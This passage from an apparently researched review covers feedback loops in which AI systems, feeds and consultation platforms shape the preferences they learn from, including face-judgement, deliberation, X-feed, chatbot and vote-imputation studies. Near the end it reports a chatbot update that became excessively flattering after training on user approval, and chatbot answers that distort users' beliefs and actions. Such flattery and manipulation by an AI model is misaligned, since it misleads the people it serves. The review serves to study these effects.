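This estimate of b treats the writing task as one round and assumes that the survey recorded people's real opinions. Its weakest assumption is that a share of sentences is comparable with a share of people. When the assistant completed a sentence that a participant had begun, only 62 per cent of its suggestions took the intended side, and using that figure raises b to 0.37. With 86 per cent, sampling error alone means b could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.31. A value near 0.2 is below the 0.3 in the earlier example with a majority and a minority, and far below the average of about 0.9 in Wu and colleagues' simulation. b cannot be estimated for the default histories because nobody measured where the texts lay on the scale of opinion.

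Applying this value round after round would be a mistake, because one session isn't enough to separate reliance from anchoring. Someone who relies heavily on the assistant but is firmly anchored takes the same first step as someone who relies on it a little and has no anchor. If the assistant is the only outside influence, the four combinations in the table all fit the measured rise from 35 to 45 per cent.

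| Anchoring k | Reliance b | "Good" after one task | After two tasks | After ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 45% | 53% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 45% | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 45% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The size of the shift also depends on the time between sessions. Suppose people have no anchoring in the model's sense, use the assistant once a month, and keep 40 per cent of any shift from one month to the next, roughly as in the follow-up with GPT-4o. The share who say "good" immediately after each use would then level off at about 50 per cent instead of approaching 86. An experiment that gave the same people the same assistant several times, at different intervals, could show which of these paths they follow.

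## Experiments in which the system also learns from the people it influences

The systems in the experiments described so far did not learn from their users. To study one that does, researchers have to build it from people's judgements, show its output to people, and compare the original judgements with what people think afterwards. Few experiments do this, but they give the most direct evidence on whether an aggregator changes the preferences it collects.

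### A small bias that an algorithm exaggerated

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot first showed each of 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

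The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again more sad. The network answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, so a bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15.

The network had almost no bias of its own. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on the correct answers, it was right 96 per cent of the time and had a bias of 1 point. It exaggerated the human bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63 per cent of them correct. A classifier outputs the most likely answer for each set rather than reproducing the proportions in its training data. If the answers were random except that 53 per cent were "more sad", the most likely answer would be "more sad" every time. When the researchers trained the network on such answers, it called every set more sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same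 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

An aggregator that reported the average answer would have returned 53 per cent in both cases. The averaging models therefore leave out a distortion that can arise when a system returns only the most likely or highest-scoring answer.

Finally, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias (49.9 per cent "more sad"). They then judged 300 more. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33 per cent of the cases where the network disagreed with them. The share of "more sad" among their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same set, also rose from 51 per cent in the first 50 sets to 61 per cent in the last 50. So the participants had learned the bias and were no longer just deferring to the network.

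Practice without the network had the opposite effect. The people who supplied the training data chose "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in their first 25 sets and 52 per cent afterwards. The network had learned partly from early mistakes that people were already correcting, and it amplified those mistakes and passed them on to other people.

### Learning from an algorithm and from other people

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. These people saw 100 of the original answers, then judged ten new sets and chose "more sad" 55 per cent of the time. The participants who saw these answers did not become measurably more biased.

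This comparison alone doesn't show that people trust algorithms more, because the network's answers were slanted by 15 points and the people's by 5. The researchers therefore also misled some participants about where the answers came from. The table shows how far participants' own "more sad" answers rose above their baseline.

| Answers that participants saw | Told they came from an AI | Told they came from a person |
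|---|---|---|
| The network's | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Other people's | 2.5 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Dividing each rise by the source's slant gives a rough measure of how much participants relied on the source. They took on between two fifths and half of the slant when they believed the source was an AI, and about a fifth to a quarter when they believed it was a person. Under either label, it made little difference who had really produced the answers. The AI label seems to have increased reliance, while the network mainly made the slant larger. With 50 people per condition, these ratios are imprecise, and in Glickman and Sharot's analysis the label significantly affected only how quickly the bias grew.

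In another experiment, participants judged the movement of dots and underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. They believed that an accurate algorithm, which had improved their judgement, had influenced them more, although both had changed their answers by the same amount.

Glickman and Sharot ran the loop with the faces only once. They did not train a second network on the last group's final answers, which had a bias of 11 points, compared with 3 in the answers used to train the first network, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. The face task had correct answers, so the change was an error, but a change in someone's preferences need not be one.

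### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Political questions are closer to preferences in this respect. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that helps small groups agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

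Each member of a group of about five first writes a short opinion in private, usually with reasons. One language model turns the opinions into candidate group statements. A second model, a reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings, weighting all members equally. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system picks one winner from 16 candidates and repeats the process until it has four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method selects one. Near-copies of a statement don't change the result under this method, unlike under the Borda count implicit in ordinary reward models.

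Members then criticise the winning statement in private. The system writes new candidates from the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms, and the members rank them. Finally, members choose between the original winner and the revised statement. In the three main sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

The equal weights apply only to the rankings the system receives or predicts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers members' preferences instead of asking for them. Members can vote on the four finalists, but they never see the statements that the predictions eliminated. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper on the system, warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or write in non-standard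 English. These people would then have less influence on the result than the voting rule implies.

### How far groups converged, and toward whom

Tessler and colleagues measured division with an index of group agreement, the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group split four to one scores 60 points. On average, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of groups. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch every four to seven discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of discussions and had not changed in 60 per cent.

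In discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew more often (29 to 32 per cent of the time) than the minority (20 to 26 per cent). Participants' average rating of the issue also moved toward the majority's side.

The statements did not favour majorities in the same way. Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a position between agreement and disagreement, then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions matched the group statement. The minority averaged 29 per cent of members, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the statements written after the criticisms, so each minority member had about 1.4 times the weight of a majority member.

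So criticism increased the minority's influence on the text while opinions moved toward the majority. Averaging can't produce this combination if everyone relies equally on the statement. Suppose seven people start at 80 and three at 20, for an average of 62. A statement that gives the three a weight of 0.36 has a position of 58.4. If everyone moved 25% of the way toward it, the average would fall to 61.1. But if the seven moved only 10% of the way and the three moved 40%, the average would rise to 65.1. Unequal reliance is one possible explanation, and it had the same effect in Wu and colleagues' model of a platform. The majority's arguments may also have been more persuasive. The measure of position in the text is also rough, since its correlation with participants' own ratings was 0.64.

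A slant in the system could also have changed people's views. In a virtual citizens' assembly, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. There was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. For instance, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

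Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward agreement when their statements leaned further that way than the members' opinions did. They found no clear relationship (p = 0.15) and argue that bias in the model did not drive the shifts. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because if the system slanted its statements equally for every group on a given question, the assembly offered only nine questions in which to detect the slant. The researchers also compared the assembly's participants only with their own earlier answers. And if the position of the statements had no effect, the convergence is harder to explain as a pull toward the statement.

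### The statement or other people's reasons

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people converge just from learning what others think. They had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups fell by 0.5 points, a change well within chance. The opinions usually came with reasons, so reading other people's reasons was apparently not enough to increase agreement.

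However, the control groups lacked both a finished statement and a common text to criticise and then see revised, and people may become attached to a statement they have helped improve. The participants who endorsed the final statement most strongly also moved furthest toward the others' original positions, but people who were already open to compromise would probably have done both. A control group that read its finished statement without taking part in the ranking or criticism would help separate these explanations.

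The convergence may not depend on AI either. In another part of the study, trained human mediators also wrote statements. Participants preferred the system's statements 56 per cent of the time, but in an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar in discussions where the human mediator's statement won.

### Critiques of the Habermas Machine

No independent team appears to have published a replication. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was. Tessler and colleagues had told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, labeling other people's answers "AI" was enough to make them more influential. This makes the objection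 plausible, but the convergence with human mediators suggests that perceived objectivity is not the whole explanation.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the result "underdetermined" because participants may have worked through their differences, or the system may have found wording that everyone could accept without changing their minds. This is a strong objection to using endorsement of the statement as evidence of common ground. It explains the shift in group agreement less convincingly, because participants also rated the original question before and after the discussions.

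Other critics doubt that consensus is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered toward agreement. Even if an aggregator built for agreement favours neither side of an issue, it has a kind of position, because it selects against statements that would leave a disagreement unresolved. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still differ.

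The fair treatment of minorities may also be hard to reproduce in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their view a minority one than at representing everyone else. The summaries did not go through the Habermas Machine's voting and criticism, so they don't show that the Habermas Machine would fail at that scale.

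### Leading raters to fit a reward model

A developer can also influence the preferences that a system records before the system shows anyone an output. Every method of learning from ratings assumes a rule for how people turn what they value into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow the assumed rule, whereas researchers usually try to improve the rule itself.

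Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. In one of the paper's illustrations, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Clip A might show the vehicle collecting three coins while moving three steps away from the goal, and clip B might show it moving three steps straight toward the goal. People could judge the clips by partial return, which is the total points within each clip: 0 for A and −3 for B. They could also judge by regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best possible play. Regret is 3 for A, because collecting the three coins takes six extra moves, and 0 for B. Under the usual exponential formula, people who follow partial return choose A 95 per cent of the time, and people who follow regret choose it 5 per cent of the time. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will therefore misread what people value.

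The researchers taught everyone the points and then tried to make their choices fit one rule or the other.

| Intervention | People per condition | Closer fit to partial return | Closer fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant effect |

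In the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question to encourage a third rule, but the new wording significantly moved choices toward regret instead. A developer who rewords a question may therefore shift the ratings in an unintended direction.

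The changed ratings usually led to reward models that played the game better. But ratings from the group that learned to calculate partial return produced worse reward models than ratings from the untrained group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they influenced only how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying values. That is a reasonable reading here, since the values were points in a game the researchers had just explained. But it is part of the design more than a finding, because the study did not measure whether participants' values changed. Someone who spends months rating chatbot answers by a rule the developer taught them might start applying it elsewhere.

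Raters may also adjust their answers unprompted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned whole groups to aggregators with different training weights and followed them over many rounds. Two recent studies come close to parts of this. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) compares groups of people with groups that mix people and language-model agents in different proportions and communicate in pairs for 40 rounds. Participants were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance was weaker when agents made up much of the group. The AI label had the opposite effect in Glickman and Sharot's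 experiment, so people's reliance on AI probably depends on the task.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) uses networks of 25 positions held by people, AI systems or a mixture. Participants read statements on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, without knowing who wrote them, and then submit a revised statement that replaces the old one at that position. In both studies, the AI systems are members of the network, and neither study appears to vary the weights of an aggregator that everyone reads.

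A full test would need to compare whole groups rather than individuals, because people who never see the output can still be influenced by it through people who do. In every round, members would talk, state their preferences and see an updated output. The groups would differ only in the output they were shown.

| What the group sees | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| No output | Change from conversation and repeated questions |
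| An average with equal weights | The effect of an aggregator that favours nobody |
| An average that favours one subgroup | Whether training weights change whose views prevail |
| An average mixed with a fixed position | Pull toward the system's own position |
| The output of a different group | The effect of reading a summary without feedback |

Researchers would also have to ask people about their preferences privately, without giving the answers to the aggregator. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what people tell the system. They could also vary how quickly the aggregator updates, since Acemoglu and colleagues predict that this affects which weights help. A survey some weeks later would show whether the changes last.

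Such an experiment could detect a large difference in weights with fairly few groups. Take the earlier example, in which the majority is twice the size of the minority, with groups of twelve who talk in the same pattern. Suppose the majority starts at 60 on some scale and the minority at 30. If everyone eventually agrees, the group settles at about 55 with a training weight of 0.90 for the majority, about 46.5 with a weight of 0.40, and about 53 with no aggregator. If the final averages of similar groups vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points, about eight groups per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two weights. Detecting the difference between the 0.90 aggregator and no aggregator would take about 100 groups, or 1,200 people, per condition. Anchoring would make both differences smaller, and halving a difference quadruples the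 number of groups required.

Replacing the participants with language models would be cheaper, but it would probably give the wrong answer in an experiment on homogenisation, because the models agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had models replay discussions from 100 human groups. Depending on the model, 86 or 96 per cent of the simulated groups ended in full agreement, a higher share than among the human groups.

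## Evidence from feeds, chatbots and consultation platforms in use

Systems in use have real users who return for months or years, but the records of their use rarely include a randomized comparison. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 70 on the length scale and its regular users also prefer answers at about 70. The chatbot may have learned this preference from its users, or it may have led people who used to like shorter answers to prefer longer ones. Or nobody's preferences may have changed, and people who like short answers may have left for another product. The match between outputs and preferences would look the same in all three cases.

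*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a single user, whose repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it out of loneliness. Timing alone doesn't establish the cause, since some other event could have led to both the isolation and the use of the assistant.

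The table shows what three study designs would find if only one explanation were true.

| Design | The system learned | The system persuaded | The system attracted like-minded users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the same people, including those who leave | Outputs move toward users | Users move toward outputs | Neither moves, but some users leave |
| Assign people at random to different systems | Groups hold the same views afterwards | Groups hold different views afterwards | Groups hold the same views afterwards |
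| Train copies of a system on different people's feedback | Copies differ | Copies are alike | Copies are alike |

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of persuasion. Following people over time gives weaker evidence, because outside events may also change their views. Researchers can also change one part of a system and give it the same inputs as before. Such an audit can show which part causes a slant, but it doesn't show whether the slant affects anyone.

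### How a recommender pools its users' behaviour

Many recommenders use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. In a simple feed, the first number might measure cooking and the second politics. To score a video for a user, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A user at (1, 0.5) and a video at (0.8, 0.2) give a score of 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which the usual formula, the logistic function, converts into a 71 per cent chance that the user will like the video.

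The system normally pools users by fitting both sets of numbers to everyone's behaviour at once. If many cooking fans click on a political video, the video's cooking number rises. The feed then shows the video to other cooking fans, including people who have never watched anything political.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens if users come to like what such a system shows them. Most of the team worked at Facebook, now part of Meta. In their model, the features of the items are fixed, and the system keeps adjusting a user's numbers to that user's reactions. The main assumption is that users run slightly ahead of the system's predictions. For an item with a positive score s and a predicted chance p of a like,

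true chance = p + γ(1 − p) × 2.33 s e^(−s²),

where γ measures how easily the user is influenced. With γ = 0.5, the user in the example likes the video 85 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 71. The system sees more likes than it expected and raises the score, but the user then runs ahead of the new prediction too. For items with negative scores, the user likes them even less than predicted.

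Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the numbers representing a user's preferences are expected to grow in overall size with every update. User and system are in equilibrium only if the user has no preferences, and the slightest preference would end that equilibrium. But this result follows almost directly from the assumption that users always react more strongly than the system predicts, and the paper does not measure this growth in real users.

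The researchers also ran a large experiment on a real video recommender, reducing users' exposure to potentially objectionable content. Engagement rose by up to 2 per cent. The recommender had apparently been showing some people more of this content than they wanted, but engagement doesn't show whether earlier recommendations had changed their tastes.

### Switching the algorithm on and off on X

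In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only the accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and did not involve the company. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

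The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on their usual one.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
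| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the "switching on" column is statistically significant, and none in the other column is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a little over half the effect of one session with a slanted writing assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Switching off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A full reversal would have moved it 0.12 in the opposite direction, and with more than 3,700 people in this part of the experiment, the researchers would almost certainly have detected that.

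A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and the share of liberal posts only from 32 to 33 per cent. It cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, yet opinion moved in a conservative direction. Users seem to have responded to the change in their feed, so counting what a feed contains at one moment may be a poor way to judge its influence.

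Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and off to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched it on began to follow more conservative political activists, so their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Participants who switched it off kept following the same accounts, some of which they had presumably found through the algorithm. The algorithm's earlier influence may therefore have persisted through the accounts they followed. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, by contrast, users return to their original opinions once they stop clicking.

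The explanation is plausible but incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the two columns of the table describe different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may have differed in ways the survey didn't record, such as how much they like to control what they read.

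### Whose position did X's algorithm promote?

The experiment provides good evidence of an induced preference shift, but it doesn't show whose position the users moved toward. The algorithm may have favoured conservative posts regardless of how users reacted to them, or it may have favoured whatever drew the most reactions, which would give active users more influence than quiet ones. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, but we would expect that under either explanation.

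Elon Musk had bought Twitter more than six months before the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. This makes the owner's politics less likely to be the whole explanation. To separate the owner's influence from the effect of users' reactions, a researcher would need to change only whose reactions the algorithm learns from.

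The algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, Republicans and independents, but attitudes changed mostly among Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the weight people give the feed depends on whether they already lean toward what it promotes, whereas most of the averaging models give a source the same weight however far it is from a person's own opinion.

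### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found so little

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

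Two related experiments, one reducing content from like-minded sources and the other reducing reshared content, did not change political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Garcia's (2023) commentary on the studies, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, says they show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing feed algorithms.

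These results conflict less with the X experiment than they seem to. The chronological-feed experiment on Meta's platforms switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. If people keep following the accounts an algorithm led them to, an experiment that begins after years of use can't measure what the algorithm did in those years. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who stopped using Facebook for a time in 2018 became less polarised, and leaving removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm.

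The experiments also measured partly different things. On X, switching the algorithm on changed people's views on current issues, which are probably less settled, but not their partisanship or the hostility between the parties. If both camps move equally far in the same direction, polarisation stays the same.

Changes to a feed can, however, affect hostility between the parties. In another experiment on X, a browser extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down in people's feeds. These posts made up about a tenth of the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that the reranking affected how the 1,256 people who completed the ten-day experiment felt about the other party. Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.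 On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility.

Differences between the platforms may also matter, since X is more political than most. An experiment could test the explanation based on followed accounts by randomly assigning new users to one of the two feeds, then switching the algorithm off for half of those assigned to the algorithmic feed.

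### What people write to chatbots after an update

Besides simulating lock-in, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. Their analysis is the closest thing to a long-term record of the feedback loop in chatbots. They assumed that each new version of a model had learned from more recent human data. Under that assumption, if the loop makes people more alike, the variety of ideas in users' messages should fall faster after each update.

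They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree has N concepts and that branch has n, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of N/n) / log N.

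D is 1 if the pairs share only the root, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of a thousand concepts. The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

| Comparison | Result for these concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 users over the whole period | Diversity fell |
| GPT-3.5-turbo users over the whole period | Diversity rose |
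| Trend after each of three model updates | Turned downward each time |
| Heavy users, each compared with themselves | Fell after updates, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

Other measures were less consistent. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell among users of both models. After one GPT-3.5-turbo update, a measure based on the spread of topics turned upward, though the change fell just short of statistical significance. For the heavy users, all six measures pointed downward, but only two significantly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

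The method tests for a bend in the trend at the date of an update. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend at that date suggests the update caused it. But the bend doesn't show that the new version made people's views more alike by returning their own ideas to them. A new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, which would change what people ask. It may also attract different users. Comparing heavy users with themselves addresses this second problem, but that comparison gave the weaker result. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell after the updates.

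The data also consist of messages, which don't directly measure opinions. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may hold the same religious views as before. A company could test the explanation more directly by giving some users a chatbot trained on recent feedback and others an otherwise identical chatbot trained without it.

### Slant in edited and explained posts

Before they built their network model of an AI that edits posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured whether real language models change the opinions in the text they edit. They tested nine models from five families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. The models turned arguments into social media posts or improved posts that people had written, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Together, the two tasks covered 13 contested topics. Classifiers then scored each text from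 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

All nine models introduced a slant, and its direction was largely the same across model families. When Gemma improved Twitter posts, it moved them in favour of every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the slant may reflect a tendency towards positive wording rather than a political leaning. Readers might still see the topics more favourably as a result.

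A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict how it will edit. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the slant of their edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, for example, their stated opinions were positive, but their edits tended to slant posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on X called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. They took 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, and ran each through X's published instructions five times. Every response contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model judged which side each claim supported.

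For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, most claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion rights than one in favour, with a range of uncertainty from 9 to 38 points.

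Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Only one significantly increased the slant, a request for "truthful and based insights" and for "challenging mainstream narratives". Adding it to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, the remaining slant was no longer statistically significant.

The posts, the model and the other instructions stayed the same, so neither learning from users nor attracting like-minded ones can explain the difference. The slant came from a decision by the developer, although the guideline doesn't mention abortion and X may not have foreseen this effect. The audit covers one topic and a small number of posts. No readers took part, so whether the explanations change what people think about abortion remains untested.

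### What happens when a company trains on approval

Users' pooled ratings can change how a chatbot behaves, as an episode at OpenAI shows. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

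This could happen without any change in users' preferences. People may always have been a little more likely to approve of an answer that praised them, and the update gave that tendency more weight. A researcher who compared only the chatbot's answers before and after the update might wrongly conclude that its users had come to like flattery more.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might call a user's partner "toxic" instead of helping the user work out what matters to them, or write every message in a romantic exchange for the user to send. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

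Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Vulnerability is not itself a harm, but it may make harm more likely.

These figures measure the potential for harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user valued beforehand or did later. There was more direct evidence from a few users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases are closer to actions that failed to express the users' preferences than to changes in those preferences.

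Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause. The people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and raised more personal subjects.

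The ratings are more informative about the feedback loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. In the researchers' tests, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the answer with more potential for distortion higher. Training a chatbot on either signal could therefore encourage such answers. Carroll and colleagues described this incentive for systems that people judge after the influence has occurred. But the higher ratings don't prove that users misjudged their own interests, since some people may want to leave certain decisions to someone else, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

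### Votes that nobody cast

A consultation platform can change the preferences it has recorded before anyone sees the result. Large consultations collect far more proposals than one person can read. In a consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals, an average of about 16 votes each, so more than 99 per cent of the possible votes were missing. Platforms often predict the missing votes, partly with the same methods that recommenders use. Polis, a tool that Taiwan used when it drew up rules for Uber, fills each gap with the average vote on that proposal before it sorts participants into groups with similar views.

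Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants vote on a proposal and 70 agree. If a model predicts that 405 of the other 900 would also agree, counting those predictions as votes lowers measured support from 70 to 47.5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such distortions occur. The researchers tested several kinds of prediction model on 14 consultations. Four of these were new to research and had nearly 90,000 participants and over a million votes between them. The researchers trained the models on 70 per cent of the votes and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

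One test is whether a model's estimate of support for a proposal falls within the range expected from the votes cast. For 70 votes in favour out of 100, that range is about 60 to 78 per cent, so an estimate of 47.5 per cent would fail. If the votes were a random sample of participants' views, a perfect model should pass for about 95 per cent of proposals. No model reached that level in any of the consultations.

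The test has a weakness, because people may not vote on a random selection of proposals. If mostly cyclists vote on a proposal for a cycle lane, a model that predicts lower support among everyone else could be right and still fail the test. The comparison with held-back votes is less open to this objection, although those votes also came only from people who had chosen to cast them. For each proposal, Lequeu and colleagues found the demographic group whose support the model misjudged most. Even the best model's error for that group averaged 21.7 percentage points.

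Predicting individual votes accurately did little to prevent these distortions. The model with the highest accuracy, adjusted for the balance of votes for and against, ranked only fifth at preserving support for proposals. This may be because filling in each person's most likely vote can turn a modest majority into near-unanimous support, much as Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated a small bias. Adding up the predicted probabilities instead would avoid this particular error.

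The groups that participants fell into were even less stable. Lequeu and colleagues grouped people by the votes they had cast, then grouped them again after a model had predicted their missing votes. On a scale where 100 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance, agreement between the two groupings averaged 22.9 for the best model. A platform that maps opinion using predicted votes may therefore show participants divisions that the predictions created.

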